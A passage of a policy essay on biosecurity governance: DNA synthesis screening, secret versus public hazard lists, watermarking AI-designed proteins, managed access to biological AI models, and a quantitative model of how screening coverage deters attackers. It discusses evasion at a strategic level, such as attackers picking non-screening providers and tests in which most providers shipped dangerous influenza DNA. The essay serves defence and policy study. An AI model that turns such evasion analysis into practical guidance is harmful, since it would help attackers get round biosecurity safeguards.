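SecureDNA's encryption suggests one way to detect related orders placed with different companies. The same piece of DNA always produces the same code as long as the key doesn't change, so a server can detect that two orders overlap without its operators being able to read either. Providers could also turn customers' verified identities into codes. If the same customer code then appeared at two companies alongside related orders, the system could alert both companies, or an investigator with the legal power to ask for names. Companies would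 have to record customers in a common format and keep the same key long enough to compare orders placed weeks apart.

Limiting reports to potentially dangerous orders protects privacy and keeps the number of false leads manageable. Suppose ten companies each receive 100 flagged orders a month, and two unrelated orders look related by chance once in 10,000 comparisons. Each company's orders form 4,950 pairs, so if the companies compare only their own orders, together they would find about five false leads a month. If they pool all 1,000 orders, there are 499,500 pairs and about 50 false leads. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of orders, so a mechanism that collected every order of synthetic DNA would need a far more precise test of what counts as related, as well as people to follow up on what it found.

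This mechanism doesn't require providers to share a screener. One company could use SecureDNA, another the Common Mechanism and a third UltraSEQ, as long as all three reported to the same place in the same form. But they would need to agree on what to report. When the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium compared four tools, the tools agreed on only about half of the sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, so companies using different tools would report very different sets of orders. S. 3741 deals with this by having the mechanism use the Secretary's official list.

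Who runs the mechanism will affect how far companies trust it. An American department could more easily pass leads to investigators, but foreign providers may be reluctant to send it customer information. Wheeler and her co-authors report that earlier screening tools funded by the US government had strong ties to defence and intelligence, which made it hard for people in other countries to trust them fully. SecureDNA's developers took no government money, to preserve the project's neutrality. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and an anonymous donor in mainland China.

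A shared record could also help after an attack. Baum and colleagues suggest storing the codes of past orders and dividing the keys among trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then check old orders for a hazard that nobody had recognised at the time, and no one would have had access to customers' sequences before then. Writing the rule for releasing the keys might be harder than building the technology.

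### A public list or a hidden one

A list of dangerous sequences is sensitive. If scientists discover that an obscure virus could cause a pandemic, adding it to a public list protects against misuse but also publicizes the discovery. SecureDNA's design lets scientists add a hazard without revealing it to the operators of the database or the keyservers, or even to other contributing scientists, so in principle nobody has to know the whole list.

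So far the secrecy has protected little, since the database contained only publicly known hazards when Baum and colleagues described the system in 2024. The SecureDNA team later told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret wasn't very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. They said it mattered mainly for the few recent discoveries that aren't yet widely known. Sherman and his co-authors disagreed and considered secrecy an important goal. They also pointed out that a much simpler system would be enough if SecureDNA gave it up.

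Secrecy prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes. Scientists were able to criticise the Select Agent list as a basis for screening because they could read it. SecureDNA shows the provider which parts of an order match a public hazard, so a customer can dispute the result. It couldn't do this for a secret hazard without revealing it, so a customer who had been wrongly refused would have little basis for a challenge.

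SecureDNA has published its software except for the part that builds the database. Sherman and colleagues relied partly on this code to audit the system's security because the written descriptions weren't detailed enough. They found weaknesses, and SecureDNA adopted their fix for the main one in a later version. The audit didn't cover the biology, so it doesn't show whether the database contains the right sequences.

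IBBIS takes the opposite approach and publishes both its code and its databases. Wheeler and her co-authors argue that this lets governments and companies confirm that the tool won't share data with third parties or flag sequences for unexpected reasons. Openness also limits what IBBIS can include. The first version used only public databases and covered only pathogens and toxins that were already regulated, and IBBIS says in its funding appeal that it has been reluctant to screen for "non-obvious" sequences.

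Testing can replace some of this scrutiny. NIST can check whether a vendor's product catches a set of trial sequences without reading the vendor's list. But an outside biologist can't learn from such a test that a particular gene is missing from the list.

The best arrangement is probably a public list for the great majority of hazards, with a small confidential supplement for recent discoveries. Several scientists from different institutions should be able to read the supplement, and each entry should have a date by which they must publish it, remove it or explain why it has to stay secret. S. 3741 leaves room for something like this, because it requires strong confidentiality standards for updating the official list but also lets the public recommend changes. IBBIS has considered a similar compromise that would require authorisation to download the more detailed information.

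### A watermark for AI-designed proteins

Screening lists help little with a sequence that resembles nothing in nature. Providers could once assume that an unfamiliar sequence came from an undiscovered organism, but now it may come from a biological AI model. Checking such orders by hand can delay legitimate research.

In July, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) announced that the company was adapting its watermarking technology to biology. In September, *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) presented the resulting family of hidden marks for AI-designed biological material. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a designer can often choose among several at a given position without spoiling the protein. SynthID Bio's algorithm steers some of those choices into a pattern. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that a provider with the right key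 could detect the pattern and check it against what the customer has said about the order.

Changing amino acids could damage the protein. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* that DeepMind tested the method on binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. The three targets were a part of the coronavirus spike protein and the human proteins VEGF-A and PD-L1. On all three, the marked designs were as likely to bind as unmarked ones, and bound as strongly. DeepMind has also worked with researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute to mark the genome of a bacteriophage designed with Evo 2, and the marked phages functioned in early tests in bacteria. The results are encouraging, but binders are only one kind of protein, and an enzyme might tolerate changes less well.

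The mark is evidence that a design came from a particular model, but it doesn't show that the protein is safe. It is reassuring only if the model's developer has taken precautions against misuse. A provider could use the mark to speed up some orders, but it would be unfair to treat every unmarked order as suspicious, because many harmless orders, including natural genes and the output of models that don't use the system, will have no mark. DeepMind acknowledges that it still has to make the mark resistant to deliberate tampering, and outside experts quoted in Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* share that concern. For now, a mark shouldn't exempt an order from the usual checks.

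A watermark helps only if model developers and DNA providers agree on it. DeepMind can build one into its own models, but providers must check for it and know what it means. *Securing the Language of Life* (2025) already proposes two other watermarks, one of which passes from a DNA sequence to the protein it encodes. If developers adopted 50 schemes, and each test wrongly detected a mark in 1% of unmarked sequences, a provider that ran all 50 tests would find a false mark in about 40% of unmarked sequences, assuming independent errors. A common scheme, or a label stating which test to run, would avoid most of these false detections.

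DeepMind has published its code and is releasing the model weights to researchers, which makes a common scheme more likely. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who gave early feedback on the paper, calls watermarking a promising addition to screening. NTI is helping to develop a standard for recording where a design came from, which could work alongside the watermark. Providers would still need to know which models to trust. A developer could vouch for its own model, as DNA companies once vouched for their own screening, or an outside body could test a model's safeguards before providers accepted its watermark.

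## Who should control access to biological AI models

A DNA provider can rely on a watermark only if someone has checked the model that produced it, and no one is currently required to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that Congress has given no agency broad authority over the use of AI in biology. NSTM-6, the November 2026 screening policy, places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of biological AI models. Those developers still decide what to release and to whom.

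### Why models are harder to control than DNA

A DNA provider that ships to the wrong customer can refuse the next order, but a developer who regrets publishing a model can do very little. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for NTI, explain why by dividing a model into its code, training data and weights. Anyone with the code and weights can run the model, retrain it, pass it on and remove any built-in safeguards. Anyone with the code and data can train an equivalent model if they can pay for the computing.

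Withholding the weights therefore protects an expensive model much better than one like RoseTTAFold, which cost only about $10,000 to train. Once all three parts are public, some version of the model will probably always be available.

One option is to leave access to the models unrestricted and rely on DNA screening, since a protein that exists only on a computer can't hurt anyone. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, support compulsory screening but doubt that it is enough, because someone might still make a dangerous new construct undetected. AI-designed sequences add to this concern because screening software may not recognise them. Screening would still be needed if the models were controlled, because copying a natural pathogen doesn't require a design model.

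### What developers have promised

Protein designers made the best-known voluntary commitments in March 2024, in *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. Their statement grew out of the same October 2023 summit that preceded Baker and Church's editorial on DNA synthesis. More than 100 senior scientists had signed by the launch, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, and the statement had 186 signatories by April 2025. They include Baker, Church, the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, and Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, two of the scientists behind Evo 2.

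The signatories make ten commitments, including to buy DNA only from providers that screen their orders, to help improve screening, and to report worrying research. They also promise to evaluate their own software continuously and to deal with any meaningful risks, which can mean limiting the release of a system whose risks they can't resolve. Openness remains the default, and they warn against exaggerating risks or treating them as "an unjustified excuse" for restricting open science.

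The promise about DNA is easy to check because a laboratory's invoices show where it bought its DNA, but the promise about software is much harder. Each signatory decides how to carry it out and which risks count as meaningful, and a gifted protein designer may know very little about biological weapons. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* describes a follow-up meeting in January 2025 that recommended further actions to scientists, policy staff and funders, but those actions are also voluntary.

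Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom signed the statement as supporters, call the commitments a crucial first step. They nonetheless expect voluntary assessment to fail because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, most model developers have no training in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to evaluate a model's risks. They point out that nobody relies on scientists' ethics alone to protect human research subjects or to keep live Ebola virus in the laboratory. Another supporter of the statement, the former White House biosecurity official Raj Panjabi, similarly calls for more than voluntary safeguards in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026).

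### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Some developers have done more than make promises. The Evo 2 team trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. The exclusion didn't cover bacteriophages, which infect bacteria.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion made the model worse at handling human viruses in general and at making predictions about them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* notes that ESM3 also did worse on virus-related tests after its developers left out viral proteins. However, once a model's weights are public, other people can weaken the effect of such an exclusion.

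Leaving human viruses out of the training data also makes a model less useful to someone designing a vaccine against one. The Evo 2 team had to weigh that drawback against the security benefit without much help. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are dangerous, so some make their best guess and leave viruses out.

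Letting each developer guess which data is too dangerous to train on is a poor basis for security. If nine developers exclude viral data and a tenth publishes a capable model trained on all of it, an attacker can simply use the tenth model, and the nine have made their own models worse for vaccine research with little security benefit. Separate lists of dangerous DNA sequences create the same problem, but it is easier to fix because a DNA synthesis provider can correct a bad list for the next order, whereas a developer can't correct a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

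### Finding the models that matter

Most biological AI models pose little risk, so any system of control needs a way to identify the riskier ones. The most systematic attempt so far is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. This is the survey that found 1,107 tools. Its researchers then assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools more closely, in eight categories ranging from protein engineering to automated experiments.

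Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index accounts for a tool's capabilities for misuse, its maturity and its availability. A model that could in theory help an attacker is less worrying if it rarely works, or if its developer has never let anyone else use it.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should be assessed case by case. The other 29 were of less concern. Eight of the 13 Red tools were already fully open, so it is too late to manage access to them. Managed access could still apply to the other five and to the next generation of models, which will probably be more capable.

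The results make oversight by a regulator look more feasible. An agency could not realistically supervise more than a thousand tools, but it could talk to the developers of 13. The index does not name the tools it assessed in detail, which avoids advertising them to attackers but also prevents a laboratory from looking up its own model or disputing the rating.

An index also goes out of date, so RAND is building a continuously updated version, with summaries for the public and details for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own models, though a good score won't count as certification that a model is safe.

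GovAI recommends that governments regularly survey the literature for published evidence of dangerous capabilities. It considers hands-on testing less practical for biological tools than for chatbots, because designing a new virus with a tool and then testing it would be dangerous and expensive. Reading papers is much safer, but it reveals only what developers have chosen to publish. It also usually happens after a tool's release, when the most effective response is no longer available.

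### A compulsory evaluation before release

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that a federal agency evaluate a narrow class of advanced models before release, regardless of who funded them, and impose safety measures where necessary. For example, the agency might let a developer offer a model online but not publish its weights. Officials would favour openness by default and decide in advance which results would count as dangerous. They could test a model's related abilities on harmless organisms to avoid making a real pathogen.

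The proposal covers two kinds of model. The first uses very large amounts of both computing power and biological data. The example threshold for computing power is 10²⁶ operations, a figure from President Biden's executive order on AI. The second needs less computing power but is trained on especially sensitive data that isn't widely available, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread.

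Evo 2, one of the most capable biological models in the world, would not have been evaluated under these criteria. It has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per letter, which gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is roughly a fiftieth of the example threshold. Evo 2's training data were also public, so it wouldn't meet the second criterion either.

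The threshold was only an example, and the same executive order set a lower one, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded that about twentyfold. But a low threshold covers many harmless models, and computing power does not reliably indicate what a biological model can do. Bloomfield and colleagues would let regulators revise the definition as the technology changes, which seems essential.

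An evaluation also has to consider how a model could be improved after release, because a developer could pass the test with a model that performs badly on dangerous tasks and publish the weights for somebody else to improve. *The time window before biological AI spreads* therefore proposes governing the period between a model's completion and its release, with evaluations that allow for what the model could plausibly gain from more data. This is sensible but makes the evaluator's job much harder, because the evaluator has to predict other people's work as well as test the developer's.

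### Controlling the data instead

If public data can restore what a developer removed, one solution is to stop the most dangerous data from becoming public. Several of the scientists who proposed compulsory evaluation in 2024 have since developed this idea in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) and the shorter *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

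| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of who uses the data |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
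| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes a variant more dangerous than the natural virus, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, with the tightest security |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that lets them analyse data without taking a copy away. They send their code to the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, in England, already handles health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained in the system would also have to stay there.

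A new federal body, the Pathogen Data Board, would set the rules, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Suppose a laboratory plans to measure how well existing antibodies recognise different versions of a human virus, so that it can update a vaccine. Before collecting any data, the head of the laboratory would classify the project, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. A committee at the institution or in the region would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. If the laboratory thought the committee had classified its data at too high a level, it could appeal to an independent body.

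The proposal includes a deadline and an appeal because of past experience with the NIH committees that decide who may see certain human genetic data. These committees can take months, scientists complain that some of the decisions look arbitrary, and it is difficult or impossible to appeal. The proposal also avoids vague standards. Under earlier rules on dual-use research, scientists had to judge whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, a question on which honest people can disagree. The Board would instead specify virus families, types of data and quantities.

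This arrangement is mixed, but more centralised than it first appears. Local committees would do much of the work, but a public body would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as federally funded scientists. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* supports this central role because self-regulating committees and an agency that funds the research may both be too close to it to judge its risks objectively. If Congress does nothing, the NIH could start with rules for its own grantees.

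The scheme has two important limitations. It applies only to newly created data, so the viral genomes that Evo 2's developers left out would stay in public databases. It also assumes that models learn the most dangerous things from laboratory measurements of what a virus does, and much less from its sequence alone. The evidence for this is incomplete, and some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and reproduce. If future models can do much more with public sequences, controls on new measurements will achieve less. The proposal acknowledges this uncertainty and calls for experiments to find out which data matter.

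The five-level framework has considerable support among scientists, but perhaps less than some reports suggest. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed it. After a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, those researchers endorsed a general call to control data so that AI can't help people build bioweapons, but not the five levels themselves.

### Checking the users

Carter and Butchello deal with access to the finished model. They interviewed people who had run or considered managed access for six biological resources, consulted 15 more experts, and discussed a draft at a workshop in September 2025. Their framework has four risk levels. At each level, the conditions for access depend on whether a user wants a copy of the model or only wants to query it through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the model on the host's computers.

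| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of organism but not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs improved carriers for gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
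| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and tested with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution or group. A user who must also show a reason for access might join a video call or show government identification, and would point to publications or other evidence of belonging to the scientific community. To verify a specific project, the developer would check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the work. DNA providers often go further for orders of dangerous sequences by asking for a biosafety officer's signature.

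A host that offers a model through an API can monitor how people use it. If the host notices an unusual number of requests, or a request for designs related to a dangerous pathogen, it can question the user or withdraw access, which it can't do once the user has a copy of the model.

Even if a developer carefully checks everyone who downloads a model, it may still leak before long. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer gives the weights to 500 verified scientists, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking them through theft, carelessness or sharing with a colleague. The chance of at least one leak in the first year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. This risk is why Carter and Butchello suggest that developers of high-risk models consider hosting even the full weights in a protected system that prevents downloads.

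Companies already use similar tiers, often for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but Google DeepMind gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Microsoft and IBBIS, the non-profit that hosts the Common Mechanism, use tiers to control access to some sensitive data and software from a study of DNA screening.

Controlling access to a model is harder for a university laboratory. Somebody has to pay for computers and lawyers and keep checking users after the student who built the model has left. Many journals and funders also require scientists to release data and software openly, so a cautious developer may have trouble publishing. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, and shared platforms to check users for many laboratories. They also ask for flexible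 criteria, so that the checks don't exclude legitimate scientists at poorer institutions.

Some foreign scientists might avoid a shared platform if an American national laboratory ran it. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A platform run by an international research body or a group of funders might have fewer of these problems. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to such a platform for its own biological AI tools.

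The framework's larger weakness is that developers would rate their own models. Evo 2 fits the description of at least level 2 because it is a general model trained on every domain of life. Under the framework, its developers should have given the weights only to identifiable users, but they published them for everyone. They might reasonably reply that they had already removed the most worrying data, but nobody outside the project has the authority to decide whether that was enough. American policy on synthetic DNA had the same weakness in 2024, when providers vouched for their own screening.

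An outside body could set a model's risk level, much as NIST now verifies DNA screeners, while developers and platforms continue to check users. A government evaluator can compare many models and has access to classified threat information, whereas a platform that serves virologists can better judge whether a virologist's request makes sense.

### What the July 2026 policy asks of AI

Federal policy has not gone nearly that far. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers federally funded research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and it addresses AI in a single paragraph. Coverage depends on whether a project involves a physical organism.

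Suppose a university team with a federal grant trains a model to propose new versions of a virus. The policy doesn't prohibit this as long as the work stays on the computer and involves no "entity of concern", such as an institution in a country that the government considers a security risk. If the team then applies for money to make one of those viruses, and the result could be dangerous, the policy requires the team and its institution to assess the risks. An independent review body makes a recommendation to the funding agency. If the experiment meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the agency can't fund it.

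This is a reasonable way to regulate experiments, and it spares thousands of computational biologists a lot of paperwork, but it leaves a large gap in how models are governed. The team could publish its weights without proposing any experiment, and someone with no federal grant could then use them. The policy doesn't require anyone to evaluate a model before release.

The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences tells its science office to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, including purely computational work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this with the outright ban on funding for some laboratory research. The group could notice a dangerous model early, but the policy gives it no power to delay a release.

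### Whether to understand the models first

Some critics favour restraint. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past bioweapons programmes, argues that officials should understand what these models can do before regulating them. Her earlier work describes even well-funded weapons programmes struggling because practical laboratory skill is hard to acquire and pass on. A model that produces a better design doesn't supply that skill, so its effect on the risk could be small.

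Sara Hooker and her co-authors offer some support for this view. They reviewed research on whether AI increases biological risk and found much of it speculative or based on immature methods. They concluded that the chatbots and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is out of date, because the review predates the AI-designed phages and the general models that now operate design tools by themselves. Their criticism of the methods is harder to dismiss, since nobody has yet shown how well a rating such as Red predicts what an attacker could do.

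Supporters of regulation can accept much of this. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the models available then might not be able to contribute substantially to a pandemic pathogen. They wanted rules in place before that changed, because if a government waits for proof of danger, that proof may come from a model that is already public. Pannu similarly told Axios that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth preparing for the worst case without knowing when it might happen.

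Uncertainty can support either side, however. If experts can't predict what models will do, officials may also choose the wrong tests and restrict the wrong models. There is less disagreement over rules that only require an evaluation. Testing is one of the main ways to understand a model, and the results are much more useful before release than after, which justifies a delay of a few weeks. A rule that restricts access needs stronger evidence. Panjabi calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, and officials could apply this idea by evaluating the most capable models now and restricting only those that cross a threshold set in advance.

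Lu and colleagues (2025) make a different objection, that the dual-use framing undervalues innovation. A committee may have to answer for approving a dangerous model, but nobody will blame it for rejecting a model that would have helped discover a medicine. Reviewers who think mainly about misuse will therefore tend to be too cautious, even if they are competent and mean well.

*Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* argues that innovation and security can support each other, and gives shared data systems with tiered access as an example. Biological models need large amounts of accurate, well-labelled data, which are scarce, and a secure system can collect and standardise data that laboratories might otherwise keep to themselves. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* adds that developers can publish their models with less worry if the most dangerous data are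 controlled. An API can also help scientists who lack the computers or programming skill to run a model themselves.

These replies are convincing for most of biology, where the proposed controls would change little. They are less convincing for research on dangerous viruses, where the data that could help an attacker are often the same data a vaccine developer needs. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes lifting restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. That would help once people are ill, but much of the work on vaccines has to happen before an outbreak, while the restrictions are still in force. Waiting a week for access would do a vaccine developer little harm, but one who waits months, as some applicants for human genetic data have, may reasonably decide to work on something else.

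## How much of the market each approach covers

Governments would still need DNA screening even if they controlled access to AI models. How well screening works depends partly on its coverage, the share of sellers, machines and orders it reaches. Supporters of voluntary screening point out that the companies that already screen make most of the world's synthetic genes. Supporters of a mandate reply that an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen. How much this gap matters depends largely on whether the attacker can identify such a company.

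### Counting the companies that screen

IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that sell gene-length DNA. About 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Many more companies make only short strands or resell other firms' DNA. In December 2025, IBBIS, the non-profit that hosts the Common Mechanism, launched a public map of the whole trade. The map covers more than 1,000 companies in 81 countries, according to the biosecurity newsletter Pandora Report (2025).

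Estimates of the share of the synthetic DNA market that is screened range from about 10% to 80%, depending on whether they count providers or orders. ARI reports that experts think 20% of orders go unscreened, so providers presumably screen the other 80%. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts providers, using the IBBIS data. Only 69 of more than 700 known providers, or about 10%, have screening that an outsider can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, so 10% is a minimum.

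Both figures could be right, because one counts orders and the other counts companies. Suppose 40 large companies handle 80% of the world's orders and screen all of them, while 160 small companies handle the rest and screen none. Screening then covers 80% of orders but only 20% of companies. The share of orders shows how often a typical customer is screened, but an attacker may choose a small company that doesn't screen. For security, the share of companies is probably the better measure, although it gives a tiny firm the same weight as a much better-known multinational.

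The best current estimate is that providers screen about 80% of orders, but only a minority of companies screen. The 80% figure is uncertain because it matches the share of world capacity that the founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) claimed in 2009, and the experts who gave the estimate may be repeating that older number.

Voluntary screening has clearly reached large companies better than small ones. Hopkins reports that by 2024 major providers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones were inconsistent. Diggans (2025), in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, reports that the IGSC grew from 23 members in 2022 to 40 in 10 countries by 2025. Even if all 40 made gene-length DNA, they would be only a fifth of the companies that do. At that pace of about six new members a year, the consortium would need another two decades to reach 160.

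### Tests of the providers

A company can have a screening programme and still ship a dangerous order. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist bought a fragment of smallpox virus DNA and had it sent to a private address, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* recounts. In a later test by Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT, 36 of 38 providers, including 12 of 13 IGSC members, shipped DNA from a dangerous influenza virus to a customer with no evident need for it. The group retested eight American non-members, and all eight shipped again.

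In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that the companies had broken no law and that the IGSC had itself asked Congress for regulation. Several consortium members later told his group that they had detected the controlled sequences but shipped the orders because the material was legal and harmless by itself. Some said they couldn't demand proof of authorisation without losing customers to less careful competitors.

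IFP describes the study's method as hotly debated. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether most providers shipped the DNA because they failed to detect the sequence or because they chose not to question the customer. A provider that missed the sequence needs better software, while one that noticed it and shipped anyway needs a rule requiring it to ask.

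Other researchers have tried to meet the objections by involving the industry. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to test providers in 2024 and 2025, using a framework developed with the providers, law enforcement and biosecurity experts. Sentinel Bio paid for the work. IFP reports that this study and two others, from 2023 and 2024, also found that screening across the industry was inadequate against a determined attacker. The researchers have not published any of the three, to avoid disclosing specific weaknesses. This is a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot check the results.

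### A model of partial coverage

Zakaria and colleagues argue that everyone's risk still depends on the least careful providers, because an attacker can go to them. Staff at Sentinel Bio disagree. In 2025 they worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who has worked on preventing misuse for more than 25 years, to estimate what partial coverage would achieve. They modeled an attacker going through four steps, with a probability for each possible outcome.

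1. The attacker may give up before ordering anything, or the police may intervene.
2. An attacker who goes ahead chooses a provider. They get the DNA if they have identified a company that doesn't screen, happen to pick one, or pick a company whose screening fails.
3. If the provider catches the order, it may report the attacker.
4. An attacker who has failed, but whom nobody has arrested or discouraged, can try again.

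If 80% of companies screen orders, and those that do catch 90% of dangerous ones, an attacker who places one order with a randomly chosen company has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of being caught. An attacker who knows which companies don't screen can order from one of them and has no chance of being caught. If half of all attackers know this, screening catches 36% of attackers' orders overall.

Repeated attempts help to explain why low coverage achieves so little. Let *p* be the probability that a provider catches an order, and suppose that each catch has an even chance of ending the plot. The attacker's overall chance of success, *S*, is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of being caught, carrying on and succeeding later:

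*S* = (1 − *p*) + ½*pS*, which gives *S* = (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − ½*p*).

The table applies this formula to an attacker who chooses at random each time. The even chance is an invented figure, and Casagrande's model is more complex.

| Companies that screen | Chance of catching one order | Attacker's chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 95% |
| 20% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 71% |
| 60% | 54% | 63% |
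| 80% | 72% | 44% |
| 100% | 90% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chance of success by only five percentage points, because someone whose order is caught at one company will probably succeed at the next. Raising it from 70% to 80% lowers that chance by ten points, because the next company will probably catch the order too, and each company that catches it has another opportunity to report the attacker.

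Deterrence makes the curve steeper. Suppose potential attackers give up if their chance of being caught on their first order is above 50%. With 90% detection, all of them would give up once coverage passed 56%, and none would before then. Real attackers would differ in how much risk they accept, so the change would be more gradual. Sentinel and Casagrande found that the benefit begins to climb quickly once coverage passes 50–60%.

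IFP chose 80% as a target because at that level screening and record-keeping would deter or catch a substantial fraction of attackers. There is no threshold at exactly 80%, and IFP says that 75% would already be far better than 30%, and 85% better still. Some attackers would get through even at 90%, so IFP also wants safeguards elsewhere, such as at contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens.

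The shape of the curve is more believable than any particular number on it, because nobody has data on how many attackers would give up or how many could identify a careless company. To allow for this, the modellers varied the strength of deterrence and the chance of arrest, but the values they tried were also guesses.

Raising voluntary coverage from 20% to 30% takes real effort from the companies involved. If security depends on coverage in this way, the increase does little until many other companies join them. IFP concludes that only mandates can raise coverage far enough. It still values voluntary screening, partly because attackers then can't count on companies in countries without a mandate to skip screening.

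### Hidden transmitters in cars

To show that partial coverage can work, IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. American cities began adopting it in the 1980s and 1990s. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars carried the device. An attacker who can't tell which DNA companies screen would be in a similar position.

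The example is good evidence that uncertainty can deter people, but it fits poorly with Sentinel's own model. Coverage of 2% seems to have been enough for cars, yet in the model 20% achieves almost nothing for DNA. This is probably because professional thieves steal many cars. A thief who takes 50 cars, each with a 2% chance of containing a transmitter, has a 64% chance of taking at least one that does. Someone planning a single attack will place far fewer orders, so each order has to carry a much higher risk to deter them.

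Car owners also notice a theft and call the police, but when a company that doesn't screen ships a dangerous order, nobody knows anything is wrong. Good records would help investigators trace the order later, but an attack may already have happened by then. A car thief wants money and can look for an easier way to get it, whereas someone who wants to kill large numbers of people may not care much about prison, though they would presumably still care about being discovered before the attack.

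Finally, LoJack was invisible, and DNA screening often isn't. Many companies advertise it, and the IGSC publishes the names of its members.

### The conflict with a public list

IFP opposes public lists of providers that screen because attackers can use them to see which companies to avoid, though it means losing a way to reward careful companies. IFP's guide appeared five months before NSTM-6, the American screening policy of November 2026, which depends on such a list to show federally funded scientists where they may buy.

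The more screening companies join the list, the more it helps an attacker find a company that doesn't screen. Suppose 160 of the world's 200 gene-length providers screen, and 100 of those 160 join. Of the 100 companies not on the list, 60 screen. An attacker who picks one of them at random has a 54% chance of being caught, compared with 72% if there were no list. If 140 of the 160 join, only 20 of the remaining 60 companies screen, and the chance falls to 30%. If all 160 join, it falls to zero.

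For now, a company may be missing from the list only because it has no federally funded customers, which preserves some uncertainty. The government could preserve more by showing the list only to university purchasing offices. But thousands of people would still have access to it, and suppliers would have good reason to announce that they had qualified.

The list is probably still worth having. An attacker could already get much the same information from the statements companies posted under the 2024 framework, and NIST's tests at least make it reliable for honest customers.

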